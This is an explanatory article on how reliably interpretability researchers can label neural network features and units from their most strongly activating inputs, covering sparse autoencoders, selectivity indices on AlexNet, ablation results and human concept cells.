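# How reliable are feature labels inferred from maximally activating inputs

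## How a feature gets its name from the inputs that activate it most

A feature label is a short description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "Arabic script", that researchers attach to one component of a neural network to say what it responds to. Usually, they run a large collection of inputs through the network, pick out the few that activate the component most, and write down what those few have in common. Neuroscientists have named brain cells in much the same way since the 1950s. Interpretability researchers use the labels to try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. This also serves AI safety, because an auditor can search the labels for components related to deception or weapons. Whether the labels are reliable enough for that depends on how much anyone can infer about a component from its ten or twenty strongest responses.

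### Why single neurons are hard to label

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through successive layers of arithmetic. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. An artificial neuron is one position in one of the intermediate lists. Its value at a given token is its activation, which a researcher can read exactly for any text. The comparable measurement for a brain cell is its firing rate while the animal looks at a picture, which is noisier. A unit is any brain cell, artificial neuron or "feature" (described below) whose response someone wants to label.

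Neurons are a poor unit to label in a language model because many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short label fits that neuron or the paper's example from vision, a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

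The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its data than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of possible activations. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly so. The slight interference between these directions does little harm as long as few properties are present at once. Most properties of text are rare enough to meet this condition. For example, very little text is Korean, and a Korean passage is seldom also an HTTP request. Under superposition, each neuron belongs to many combinations and activates for all of them.

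Superposition cannot fully explain why neurons are polysemantic, though. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a small calculation. Suppose that text always comes in one of four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token, and that the network has a single neuron, either on or off. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty but has to split its probability among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average penalty of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and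 the penalty drops to ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces the penalty, so it favours the neuron that responds to two contexts.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits activity into features

Since they could not train the polysemanticity away, Bricken and colleagues left the model as it was and looked for better units inside it afterwards. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few active directions out of many. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the list of a layer's $n$ activations at one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns it into a longer list $\mathbf{f}$ of $m$ numbers:

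$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$W_e$ is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, and $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so each entry $f_i$ is either zero (feature $i$ is off) or positive (it is on, to that degree). This $f_i$ is the feature's activation, the number by which researchers later rank inputs. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity:

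$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Column $i$ of the weight table $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ adds up those directions, each in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss small over a large set $X$ of recorded activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1\Big)$$

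The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations times a constant $\lambda$, and it penalizes having many features on at once. Bricken and colleagues fix every column of $W_d$ at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the second term by lengthening the columns and shrinking the activations, without making the activations any sparser.

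The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, and researchers hope that such parts will also make sense to people. Neither term in the loss measures meaning or how the model later uses the activity. After training, a feature therefore has a number and a direction but no name.

The hope has some support. One member of the study's team scored a mix of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, on a scale that ran to 14 and rewarded a confident, specific and consistent interpretation. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where a 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis. He was the only rater, and not an independent one, but the gap is wide. The small model had 512 neurons in the layer under study, and the SAE that got most of the attention had 4,096 features. Eight months later Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*,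 applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, with SAEs of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token. Studying 34 million features one at a time is impractical, which is a large part of why quick labels are attractive.

### From a ranked list to a label

Feature 31,164,353 of the largest of those SAEs illustrates the procedure. Templeton and colleagues took their texts from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research collections. The model processes each text up to its middle layer, where the encoder computes the feature's activation at every token. Nearly all the values are zero. Software saves the rest with the surrounding words, sorts them, and shows the top 20 as snippets, with darker shading on tokens where the activation is higher. The paper prints five of the 20 for this feature, and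 all five mention the Golden Gate Bridge by name. In one, travellers have to hurry to see it before sunset, and in another, a writer compares the colour of another bridge with it. A reader looks through the list and labels the feature "Golden Gate Bridge".

Some teams stop there. Others score the label by asking someone who has not seen the feature's activations to use it to predict where the feature will be active in fresh text. They then compare the prediction with the recorded activations. Because there are so many features, language models do much of the labeling and scoring. A model called the explainer writes the label, and a scorer tests it.

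Templeton and colleagues treat the maximally activating inputs as the most extreme examples of what the feature represents. They also collect random examples from bands of activation between zero and the maximum, but the examples they most often show readers are the ones with the highest activation.

### Where the practice comes from

Neuroscientists used this method on biological neurons before it was applied to artificial networks. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found an "edge detector", a cell that fired strongly at edges of a certain orientation. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that each of five classes of cell in the frog's retina responded to a different pattern of light and movement. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, calls such a pattern the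 cell's trigger feature, and suggests that the strength of the response signals how certain it is that the feature is present. In 1972 he made the idea part of a general "neuron doctrine" for perception. If stronger responses do signal greater certainty, then the inputs that activate a unit most are the clearest examples of its feature, and it makes sense to name the feature from them.

In 1964, however, Barlow and two co-authors accepted much of what Lettvin's group had said about the frog but added that "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units", a sentence reprinted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014). Barlow also thought that, in recognising a pattern, responding to it was easier than staying silent at incidental stimuli that share some of its features. A list of strong responses does not show which stimuli leave a unit silent. Lettvin later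 made fun of the extreme version of the idea. According to *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019), the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron for one person and nothing else, began as a joke in a lecture he gave in 1969. The serious successor to that joke is the debate over concept cells, neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to different pictures of one person or thing.

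Machine learning took up the method in 2009. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, reasoned that the pattern to which a unit responds most "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". One could look for that pattern among existing images, they wrote, but then one has to decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common, and often only part of an image is responsible for the response. They preferred to compute the best input directly, a technique they named activation maximization:

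$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert=\rho} h(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $h(\mathbf{x})$ is the unit's activation on input $\mathbf{x}$, and the condition fixes the input's overall size at $\rho$. The search starts from random pixels and changes them step by step to raise the activation. Nine random starts mostly led to about the same picture, which surprised the team and encouraged them to think that a unit's activation has one dominant peak. However, their networks were small and were trained on handwritten digits and tiny patches of natural images.

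Units in the larger image classifiers that followed did not always fit a single label. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), mentions a face unit that responds to lions as well as to people. By then it was common to show a grid of the nine real images that activated a unit most, and the survey warns that all nine may come from only one of the several kinds of image that the unit responds to. It also warns that a top image may contain more than one thing that could activate the unit. If the image shows a bird on a branch, the unit may respond to the bird or to the branch.

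*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) examined which images most activated single neurons in a network for handwritten digits. The top images for each neuron had something visible in common, such as a straight diagonal stroke. But so did the top images along random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons in the layer. This is probably because images at the far end of any direction lie close together in the network's internal space, and images that are close together there tend to look alike. The test used simple pictures, and SAEs exist because neurons are poor directions. Still, a shared theme among the top inputs is easier to find than it seems, so it is weak evidence that the unit is special.

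### Three claims in one label

"Golden Gate Bridge" sounds like a single statement about a feature. Bricken and colleagues set out to establish several things separately for each feature they examined closely, and three of them are things that a reader will naturally take a label to mean:

- **Precision:** when the unit is active, the concept is present.
- **Sensitivity:** when the concept is present, the unit is active.
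- **Effect:** the unit influences the model's behaviour in a way that fits the concept.

Precision and sensitivity are proportions, and both depend on how high an activation has to be before it counts as "active". With $C$ for "the input fits the label" and $t$ for the threshold,

$$\text{precision}(t)=P(C\mid f>t),\qquad \text{sensitivity}(t)=P(f>t\mid C).$$

An invented feature shows how far apart they can lie. Take a collection of 100,000 passages, 400 of which are about lighthouses. The feature is active on 1,000 passages, with values up to 10. Its top 20 are all about lighthouses, so someone labels it "lighthouses". A full count of the collection would give this:

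| Activation | Passages | About lighthouses | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 8 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 5% |
| above 4 | 200 | 150 | 75% | 37.5% |
| above 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 50% |

The person who wrote the label saw only the precision in the first row. The other 800 active passages might be about fog or harbours, and half of the lighthouse passages do not activate the feature. A second feature could have the same top 20 but be active on all 400 lighthouse passages and nothing else. It would get the same label, which would be correct for that feature. Adding a few more snippets from the top would not help much, because the passages that activate a feature most are not a representative sample of all the passages that activate it.

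The list also doesn't show how the feature affects the model's output. The model might rely heavily on the lighthouse feature when choosing its next word, or later layers might not use it at all. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own examples, writing that in principle "a feature could consistently respond to something, and then have no function". To find out, an experimenter has to remove the feature's contribution from the model's activity, or force it to a high value, and see whether the output changes.

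Even the inputs that activate a feature most can fit more than one label. Twenty passages about lighthouses are also about tall structures by the sea, and if the feature responds to any such structure, the label "lighthouses" is too narrow.

Both Anthropic papers offer a reasonable defence of looking at the peak, arguing that the largest activations have the largest effect on what the model does and so matter most to get right. The argument is strong for the one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, but Bricken and colleagues admit that it is not conclusive for deeper models. It also applies to single tokens more than to a feature's overall effect. If the lighthouse feature averages 9 on its top 20 passages, 6 on the next 180 and 2 on the last 800, the top 20 supply about 6% of its total activation.

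Anthropic's papers use "specificity" to mean precision, but in signal detection and medicine it means the true-negative rate, which is the share of inputs not fitting the label that leave the unit silent. The lighthouse feature is silent on 98,800 of the 99,600 passages that have nothing to do with lighthouses, so its true-negative rate is 99.2%, while its precision is 20%. When a concept is rare, almost any sparse feature has a high true-negative rate. The word "precision" is therefore less likely to mislead, including for the results that Anthropic reports as specificity.

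For a few real features, researchers have checked all three claims. Arabic script is a good test case because a computer can identify and count it using character codes. It made up 0.13% of the one-layer model's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature was active. Precision ranged from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% above an activation of 5. Sensitivity was less consistent. In a few random examples, the feature missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, five times, and each time another Arabic feature was active instead. To test the feature's effect, researchers removed it, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

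Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these features because they were easy to analyse. Character codes can't identify a more abstract subject, such as fantasy games. For the more abstract features of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues tried to establish only precision and effect. They had found sensitivity difficult to measure, partly because it is hard to produce an unbiased set of texts about a concept, and partly because a feature may stand for something narrower than its top examples suggest. They did run a basic sensitivity check on the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which was strongly active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

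## Selectivity indices give different verdicts on the same unit

Sensitivity is easier to measure in image classifiers than in language models. ImageNet, the standard dataset for training image classifiers, sorts over a million photographs into 1,000 classes, so a researcher can count every hit and miss for any unit and class. Researchers have used such counts in a long argument about selectivity indices, single numbers for how exclusively a unit responds to one class. Several indices are in common use, and they can give completely different results for the same unit.

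Most of the argument has been about AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It passes a photograph through five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), in which each unit applies one small filter at every position in the image. Next come two layers of 4,096 units each, fc6 and fc7, and an output layer, fc8, with one unit for each class. People want to label the units in the hidden layers before fc8, but training specifies only what the output units should respond to.

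### Five ways to score a unit against a class

The simplest index is the precision of the top images. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, showed crowd workers the 60 images that activated a unit most, cut down to the region responsible for the response. The workers named the common theme in their own words and marked the images that did not fit it. Three planted images that did not belong caught careless workers. The unit's score is the share that fits:

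$$\text{precision}_{60}=\frac{\text{top 60 images that fit the theme}}{60}$$

About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%, which later papers treated as the bar for an "object detector".

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience that uses every image instead of 60. They averaged a unit's activation over each class, took the class with the highest average, $\mu_{max}$, and compared it with the average over all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

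$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) is 0 if a unit responds equally, on average, to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. A score of 0.9 means that the unit's average activation is 19 times as high for the class that activates it most as for the rest.

CCMAS is based on average activations, so it can misrepresent how selective a unit is. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) shows this with invented units. One responds to a single image in a class of 100 and to nothing else, yet its CCMAS is 1, the maximum. Another has a CCMAS of only 0.06 because it responds strongly to every class, even though it always responds slightly more strongly to one of them and a threshold could separate that class without error.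 The paper also describes a real unit in fc7 with a CCMAS of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, although the most common class among its top 100 images was orangutans, at 14%.

The other three indices compare individual images. Let $A$ be the set of images in a class and $f(x)$ the unit's activation on image $x$. The unit has localist selectivity for $A$ if every member of the class activates it more than every non-member does:

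$$\min_{x\in A} f(x)>\max_{y\notin A} f(y)$$

This is the grandmother cell written as an inequality, and a single stray image is enough to break it. Recall at perfect precision turns the yes-or-no test into a proportion, by counting the members that outrank every non-member:

$$R=\frac{\big|\{x\in A: f(x)>\max_{y\notin A} f(y)\}\big|}{|A|}$$

Maximum informedness searches instead for the threshold $t$ that best separates the class from the rest:

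$$J=\max_t\big[\text{sensitivity}(t)+\text{specificity}(t)-1\big]$$

Specificity here is the true-negative rate. A localist unit scores 1, and a unit whose activation is unrelated to the class scores about 0. Sensitivity is a share of the members and specificity a share of the non-members, so $J$ does not depend on how common the class is. Scores are therefore comparable between common and rare classes, but the threshold that maximizes $J$ can be a poor one for finding members of a rare class.

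### The Monarch butterfly unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared these indices on the same units. They ran ImageNet through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. To measure precision, they counted how many of a unit's top 60 images belonged to a single class.

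AlexNet has many selective units by the lenient indices, but none in any hidden layer by the localist test. In fc7 alone, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487, two thirds of those tested, had a CCMAS above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision among hidden units was 0.08, for an fc7 unit that responds most strongly to Monarch butterflies. That unit had a precision of 0.97 and a CCMAS of 0.9, but at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the butterfly photographs did.

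Gale and colleagues studied another butterfly unit, number 1199 in fc6, most closely. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 are Monarch butterflies, so anyone labelling it from those images would confidently write "Monarch butterfly". Its CCMAS of 0.92 would seem to confirm the label. But those 59 are only about 5% of the 1,241 correctly classified Monarch butterflies in the collection. The rest are spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 butterflies, all easy for a person to recognise, do not activate the unit at all.

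Lowering the threshold brings in more butterflies but far more other images. The unit's maximum informedness is 0.82, so at the best threshold the share of butterflies above it exceeds the share of other images above it by 82 percentage points. If that threshold catches 90% of the butterflies, it also lets through 8% of the other images. There are 720,295 other images, about 580 for every butterfly, so the unit detects 1,117 butterflies and about 57,600 other images, which makes roughly 98% of its detections wrong.

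| Threshold | Images above it | Butterflies among them | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the top 60 | 60 | 59 | 98% | 5% |
| Best informedness, if it catches 90% | about 58,700 | about 1,117 | 2% | 90% |
| Zero | about 124,800 | 1,169 | 0.9% | 94% |

Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of detections are wrong. That is slightly too high to be consistent with their informedness score, because with 72 butterflies at zero, the share can't exceed about 98.7%, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. They call this figure a false alarm rate, which might confuse readers. The term normally means the share of non-members above the threshold, which is only 8% in the worked example.

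The 98% reflects the rarity of butterflies as well as the unit's faults. If half of the photographs were butterflies, 92% of the images above the same threshold would be butterflies. Even in the actual set, an image above the threshold is about eleven times as likely to be a butterfly as an image picked at random. But rarity alone doesn't explain the unit's poor performance. Arabic script was even rarer in Bricken and colleagues' text, yet it made up most of the tokens on which their Arabic feature was active, while butterflies make up under 1% of the photographs that activate the butterfly unit.

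CCMAS gives the unit a high score because it compares average activations, ignoring the number of images in each group. Butterflies activate the unit at 39.2 on average, and a CCMAS of 0.92 implies an average of about 1.6 for everything else. But the other images far outnumber the butterflies, so butterflies account for only about 4% of the unit's total activation.

### What the stricter indices miss

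The strict indices can give a low score to a unit that does its job, as Gale and colleagues pointed out in 2019. The goldfinch unit in AlexNet's output layer is meant to score how much a photograph looks like a goldfinch, and almost every goldfinch activates it more than most other images do. Its recall at perfect precision is still only 8.4%, because a few other photographs rank very high. That was among the best results in the layer, where the average was about 5%. The best hidden unit's 8% looks less bad by comparison.

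The verdict also depends on what the unit is supposed to detect. In the 2019 comparison, the average conv5 unit had only 9.6% of its top 100 images in any one class. Zhou's crowd workers had passed about 60% of units at a 75% precision threshold in a network with the same architecture, but they could name any theme they liked, including "horizontal lines" or "blue". For AlexNet's wheel unit, a person would see 60 wheels and give it a high precision, while a program counting class labels would find the images spread over several kinds of vehicle. The butterfly unit may be a similar case. Gale and colleagues think it responds to some unknown visual feature that is more common in Monarch butterflies than in other classes. If so, another label could fit the unit well, but its top 60 images don't show what that label is.

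Generated images did not help much. Gale and colleagues used activation maximization, with an image generator to keep the results realistic, to make 100 images for each unit. They showed these as a grid to online participants, 333 in all, who judged whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the participants said yes for 4.3% of the conv5 units, 3.1% of the fc6 units and 59% of the output units. Among the units people agreed about, the object they named matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most for only 34% in conv5 and 23% in fc6, compared with 95% in the output layer. These figures concern whole objects only. The practice trials taught participants to answer "no" if the images shared just a colour, shape or texture, so a unit that reliably detects stripes would count as uninterpretable.

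A fourth method, Network Dissection, works from the position of the object in the picture. It uses a collection of 60,000 images in which people have marked where each of over a thousand concepts appears, pixel by pixel. The program marks where a unit is strongly active and compares the two maps:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels marked in both maps}}{\text{pixels marked in at least one map}}$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its intersection over union (IoU) score is above 0.04, so the region where the unit is active and the region showing the concept can be mostly different. Gale and colleagues took the highest-scoring "bus" unit from each of three newer networks and tested it on ImageNet, which has three classes of bus. Buses made up 53% of the top 60 images for one unit, 27% for another, and none for the third. The third unit does respond more to buses, with an average activation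 of 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for other images, but no one would have arrived at the label "bus" from its maximally activating inputs.

The bus test is a little unfair to Network Dissection. ImageNet gives each photograph only one class, so a response to a bus in the background of a photograph labelled as something else may count as an error. Two of the three networks had also learned to recognise scenes rather than objects. Even so, 0.04 is a low threshold for calling a unit a "detector".

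### Weak firing and Treves-Rolls sparseness

Neurophysiologists often want to know how many stimuli a cell responds to, without naming a class. The measure that Edmund Rolls and Alessandro Treves developed takes the cell's mean firing rate $r_j$ for each of $S$ stimuli and computes

$$a=\frac{\big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_j r_j\big)^2}{\frac{1}{S}\sum_j r_j^2}$$

A lower value of $a$ means a more selective cell. If the cell fires at one fixed rate for some stimuli and is silent for the others, $a$ is exactly the fraction of stimuli that it responds to. People therefore tend to read $a$ as that fraction even when the cell is never quite silent. The reported average for one kind of cell in the macaque hippocampus is 0.34, which suggests that each cell helps represent about a third of what the animal sees.

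Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, explain why that reading can be badly wrong. Suppose a cell sees 100 pictures and fires ten times a second for one, three times a second for 33 and not at all for the other 66. A threshold at five spikes a second gives a sparseness of 1%. The mean rate is 1.09 and the mean squared rate is 3.97, so $a$ is $1.09^2/3.97$, or 30%. Setting the weak responses to zero lowers $a$ to 1%, while setting only the strong response to zero raises it just to 33%, so the response that made the cell interesting has little effect on the index here.

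In general, if strong responses are rare enough, $a$ approaches a value that depends only on the mean $r_0$ and standard deviation $\Delta r_0$ of the weak ones:

$$a\to\frac{1}{1+(\Delta r_0)^2/r_0^2}$$

Magyar and Collins conclude that the thresholded count is the more relevant measure for cells like those in the human medial temporal lobe, most of which they estimate respond to about one stimulus in a thousand. Their conclusion requires that weak firing almost never crosses the threshold and that strong firing nearly always does. They consider a threshold less appropriate for cells that fire fast most of the time and vary their rate. They also object to averaging $a$ over a population, because in human recordings $a$ ranges from below 0.1 in many cells to nearly 1 in others.

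Their argument assumes that the weak firing is unimportant. That is plausible for a cell with rare bursts, because the cells that receive its signals could respond to the bursts and ignore the rest. It is less plausible for AlexNet, because each unit in fc7 multiplies the fc6 activations by fixed weights and adds them up. A weak activation therefore contributes in proportion to its size, and the butterfly unit's many weak activations all go into the sum. A threshold that is reasonable for a hippocampal cell may discard activity that matters in an artificial network.

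Switching to another index does not remove the difficulty. Some physiologists use kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution lies in extreme values, or fit a curve to the largest tenth of a cell's responses. Dong, Liu and Hu tested both methods on thousands of simulated neurons and found that the results varied widely under some conditions (*Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, 2017).

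### Whether selective units matter to the network

These indices describe only what activates a unit. Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units are also important to the network. They used three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for small photographs and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They ablated one unit at a time by setting its activation to zero, then measured how much worse the network performed. For digits, the rank correlation between a unit's CCMAS and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. For the small photographs it was -0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing the others.

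Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching for the inputs that activate a unit most, "may be misleading", since these may not be the units the network depends on. They cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, and that it was unclear whether the result would hold for units selective for other features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) responded with the same kind of test in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but measured the damage to each class. One of their networks, an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, has a unit that responds to beds. Removing that unit lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, which on its own seems consistent with the earlier result. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 moves the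 overall average by 0.06 points, so an experimenter who looks only at the average will miss it. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

With 365 classes, the worst-hit class will sometimes look bad by chance, but chance would not explain why the worst-hit classes generally matched the pictures that activate the unit. Across all the units, CCMAS predicted the damage to the worst-hit class well but, as Morcos had found, predicted overall damage poorly.

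Gale and colleagues explained the negative result differently, arguing that CCMAS is too flawed an index to pick out the units that matter. The 2018 experiments count against this as the main reason. Zhou's team used the same formula and found that it did predict damage to single classes, so the result changed because they measured a different outcome.

Meta AI (2020) argued that if a network can recognise cats just as well without "cat neurons", researchers should not try to understand networks through cat neurons, and should study large groups of neurons instead. This is a fair warning about networks in general, but a network that has such neurons can still rely on them, even if another network manages without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) repeated the overall test on ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, and again found that once the network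 was fully trained, removing class-selective units harmed accuracy less than removing random ones. Tests on single classes still find that removing selective neurons has a larger effect than removing random ones, and not only in image models. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes an audio model in which switching off neurons specific to certain musical genres affected the classification of those genres, while switching off random neurons had no effect.

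### What counts as a detector

Gale and colleagues concede that the dispute is partly about what "object detector" means. One could reserve the term for localist units, or extend it to any unit that has both recall and precision above 50% at some threshold. They write that an even lower standard might be defensible, but not one that a unit can meet with 8% recall at perfect precision. They accept that removing selective units hurts performance on the matching classes more than on others, but in their view this shows that the units respond to something correlated with the class, not that they detect it.

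Zhou's team had a reason to expect low sensitivity from single units. In the 2014 network for scenes, they found 15 units for buildings and six for lamps, each of the six responding to a different type of lamp. A unit that responds to one type will miss most lamps because the label "lamp" is too broad, not because the unit is defective. A person who looks only at the unit's top images may well choose that label. Zhou and colleagues also tested some units beyond their top 60 images, using 8,220 scenes in which every object was marked, and reported that many performed very well, which supports calling them detectors better than the 75% rule does.

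Jeffrey Bowers, one of Gale's co-authors, and his colleagues had found units that pass even the localist test. These units, in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, were perfectly selective for one letter or word. They appeared when the network had to hold several words in memory at once, but not when it learned words one at a time. Bowers's explanation is that overlapping patterns for several words would blend together, whereas dedicated units keep the words distinct. AlexNet processes one picture at a time, so it doesn't need to keep several items distinct in this way. But the recurrent networks were also tiny, as Gale and colleagues point out, and size may explain the difference instead.

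AlexNet is an old model, and its percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones. But newer vision models are not obviously easier to label. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used human judgements to compare nine models and did not find that larger models or larger training sets improved interpretability. The latest designs appeared less interpretable than older ones.

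Selectivity indices also disagree with one another. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four standard measures of face selectivity to a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. One measure classed up to 20% of the units in a layer as face-selective, while the other three never exceeded 3%. When the researchers pooled each filter's responses over the whole image, a different measure gave the highest share, at up to 35%. They also ranked filters by how much removing them damaged face recognition, and the measure closest to this ranking had an absolute correlation with it of only 0.29. However, they could tell individual faces apart about equally well using 96 filters selected by any of the four measures. An index can therefore identify a useful group of units even if it is a poor basis for claims about any one of them.

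Papers also use different names for the same index. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares about ten metrics for judging whether a description fits a neuron, and lists Zhou's top-60 score as "recall". Gale and colleagues call the same score precision. Both names are correct. The share of activating images that belong to the class is precision if the unit is treated as a detector of the class, and recall if the label is treated as a prediction of the unit's activity. Readers therefore need to know which definition of recall a paper uses, since the butterfly unit's recall is 98% under one and 5% under the other.

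## Concept cells: what one response in a hundred pictures can show

An experimenter can test a unit in AlexNet on every photograph in ImageNet and count the hits and misses, but a neuroscientist recording from a person usually has about half an hour and a hundred pictures. In that time, a concept cell in the human medial temporal lobe (MTL), which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, may fire at every picture of one person and stay almost silent for the rest. Researchers name the cell after the person in those pictures. A name like "Jennifer Aniston" fairly describes the cell's responses in that half hour. Whether it describes the cell in general depends on how the cell responds to the thousands of other people and things that the patient knows but did not see.

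### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Researchers make these recordings in people with epilepsy that drugs don't control. Before operating, surgeons may implant electrodes for a week or more to find where the seizures start, and fine wires at the tips pick up the spikes (electrical pulses) of nearby cells. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight such patients in 21 sessions. They showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, six times each. Within a few hours, they worked out which pictures had evoked a response and showed the patient three to eight different views of what each one depicted.

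They took the median number of spikes over a picture's six presentations, counting from 0.3 to 1 second after the picture appeared. They counted this as a response if the median was at least two spikes and exceeded the baseline, the average before the picture, by at least five standard deviations. The two-spike minimum matters for cells that hardly ever fire. For the Aniston cell, five standard deviations above the baseline came to only 0.82 spikes.

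By this rule, 132 of the 993 units responded to at least one picture. On average, a responsive unit responded to 2.8% of the pictures. Only 343 units were clearly single cells, and the others were mixtures of neighbouring cells whose spikes the software could not separate.

The famous cell, in one patient's left hippocampus, responded to all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. All seven ranked above every other picture, so on this small set the cell passes the localist test. Every hidden unit that Gale and colleagues tested in AlexNet failed it, but the test is far easier to pass with 80 non-members than with 720,000.

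To find other cells like it, Quian Quiroga and colleagues computed the chance that a random picture of a particular person evokes more spikes than a random picture of anything else. This chance, the area under the ROC curve, is 1 for the Aniston cell and about 0.5 for a cell with no preference. They called a unit invariant if its area was larger than the areas for 99 random, equally large groups of pictures. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 met this criterion, with a median area of 0.94. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people or things.

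These units seem to respond to more than a visual pattern. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the letters of her name, but not to other women dressed as Catwoman. A third recording, from a mixture of cells, responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient thought both buildings were the opera house, so the activity matched that belief. However, only eight of the 132 responsive units responded selectively to both a person and that person's name. The proportion was higher in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), where 86 of 314 units that were selective for exactly one picture also responded to the written name. That study uses the term "concept cell" only for those 86.

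Quian Quiroga and colleagues wrote in their 2005 paper that they did not mean to imply that single neurons code "uniquely for discrete percepts", though the paper is often cited as the discovery of grandmother cells. They gave three reasons. Some units had responded to more than one person or object, and the sessions had covered only a tiny part of what a patient could recognise. The third reason was that they had found pictures the cells responded to. If a cell responded to just one of the thousands of things a person knows, a set of a hundred pictures would almost certainly not include it.

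### Estimating sparseness from a few responses

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned that third reason into a calculation. Quian Quiroga was one of the team. Let $a$ be a cell's sparseness, the fraction of all stimuli to which it responds. Suppose that a cell either responds to a picture or does not, and that its responses to different pictures are independent. The probability of exactly $s$ responses to $S$ pictures is then

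$$P(s\mid a)=\binom{S}{s}\,a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

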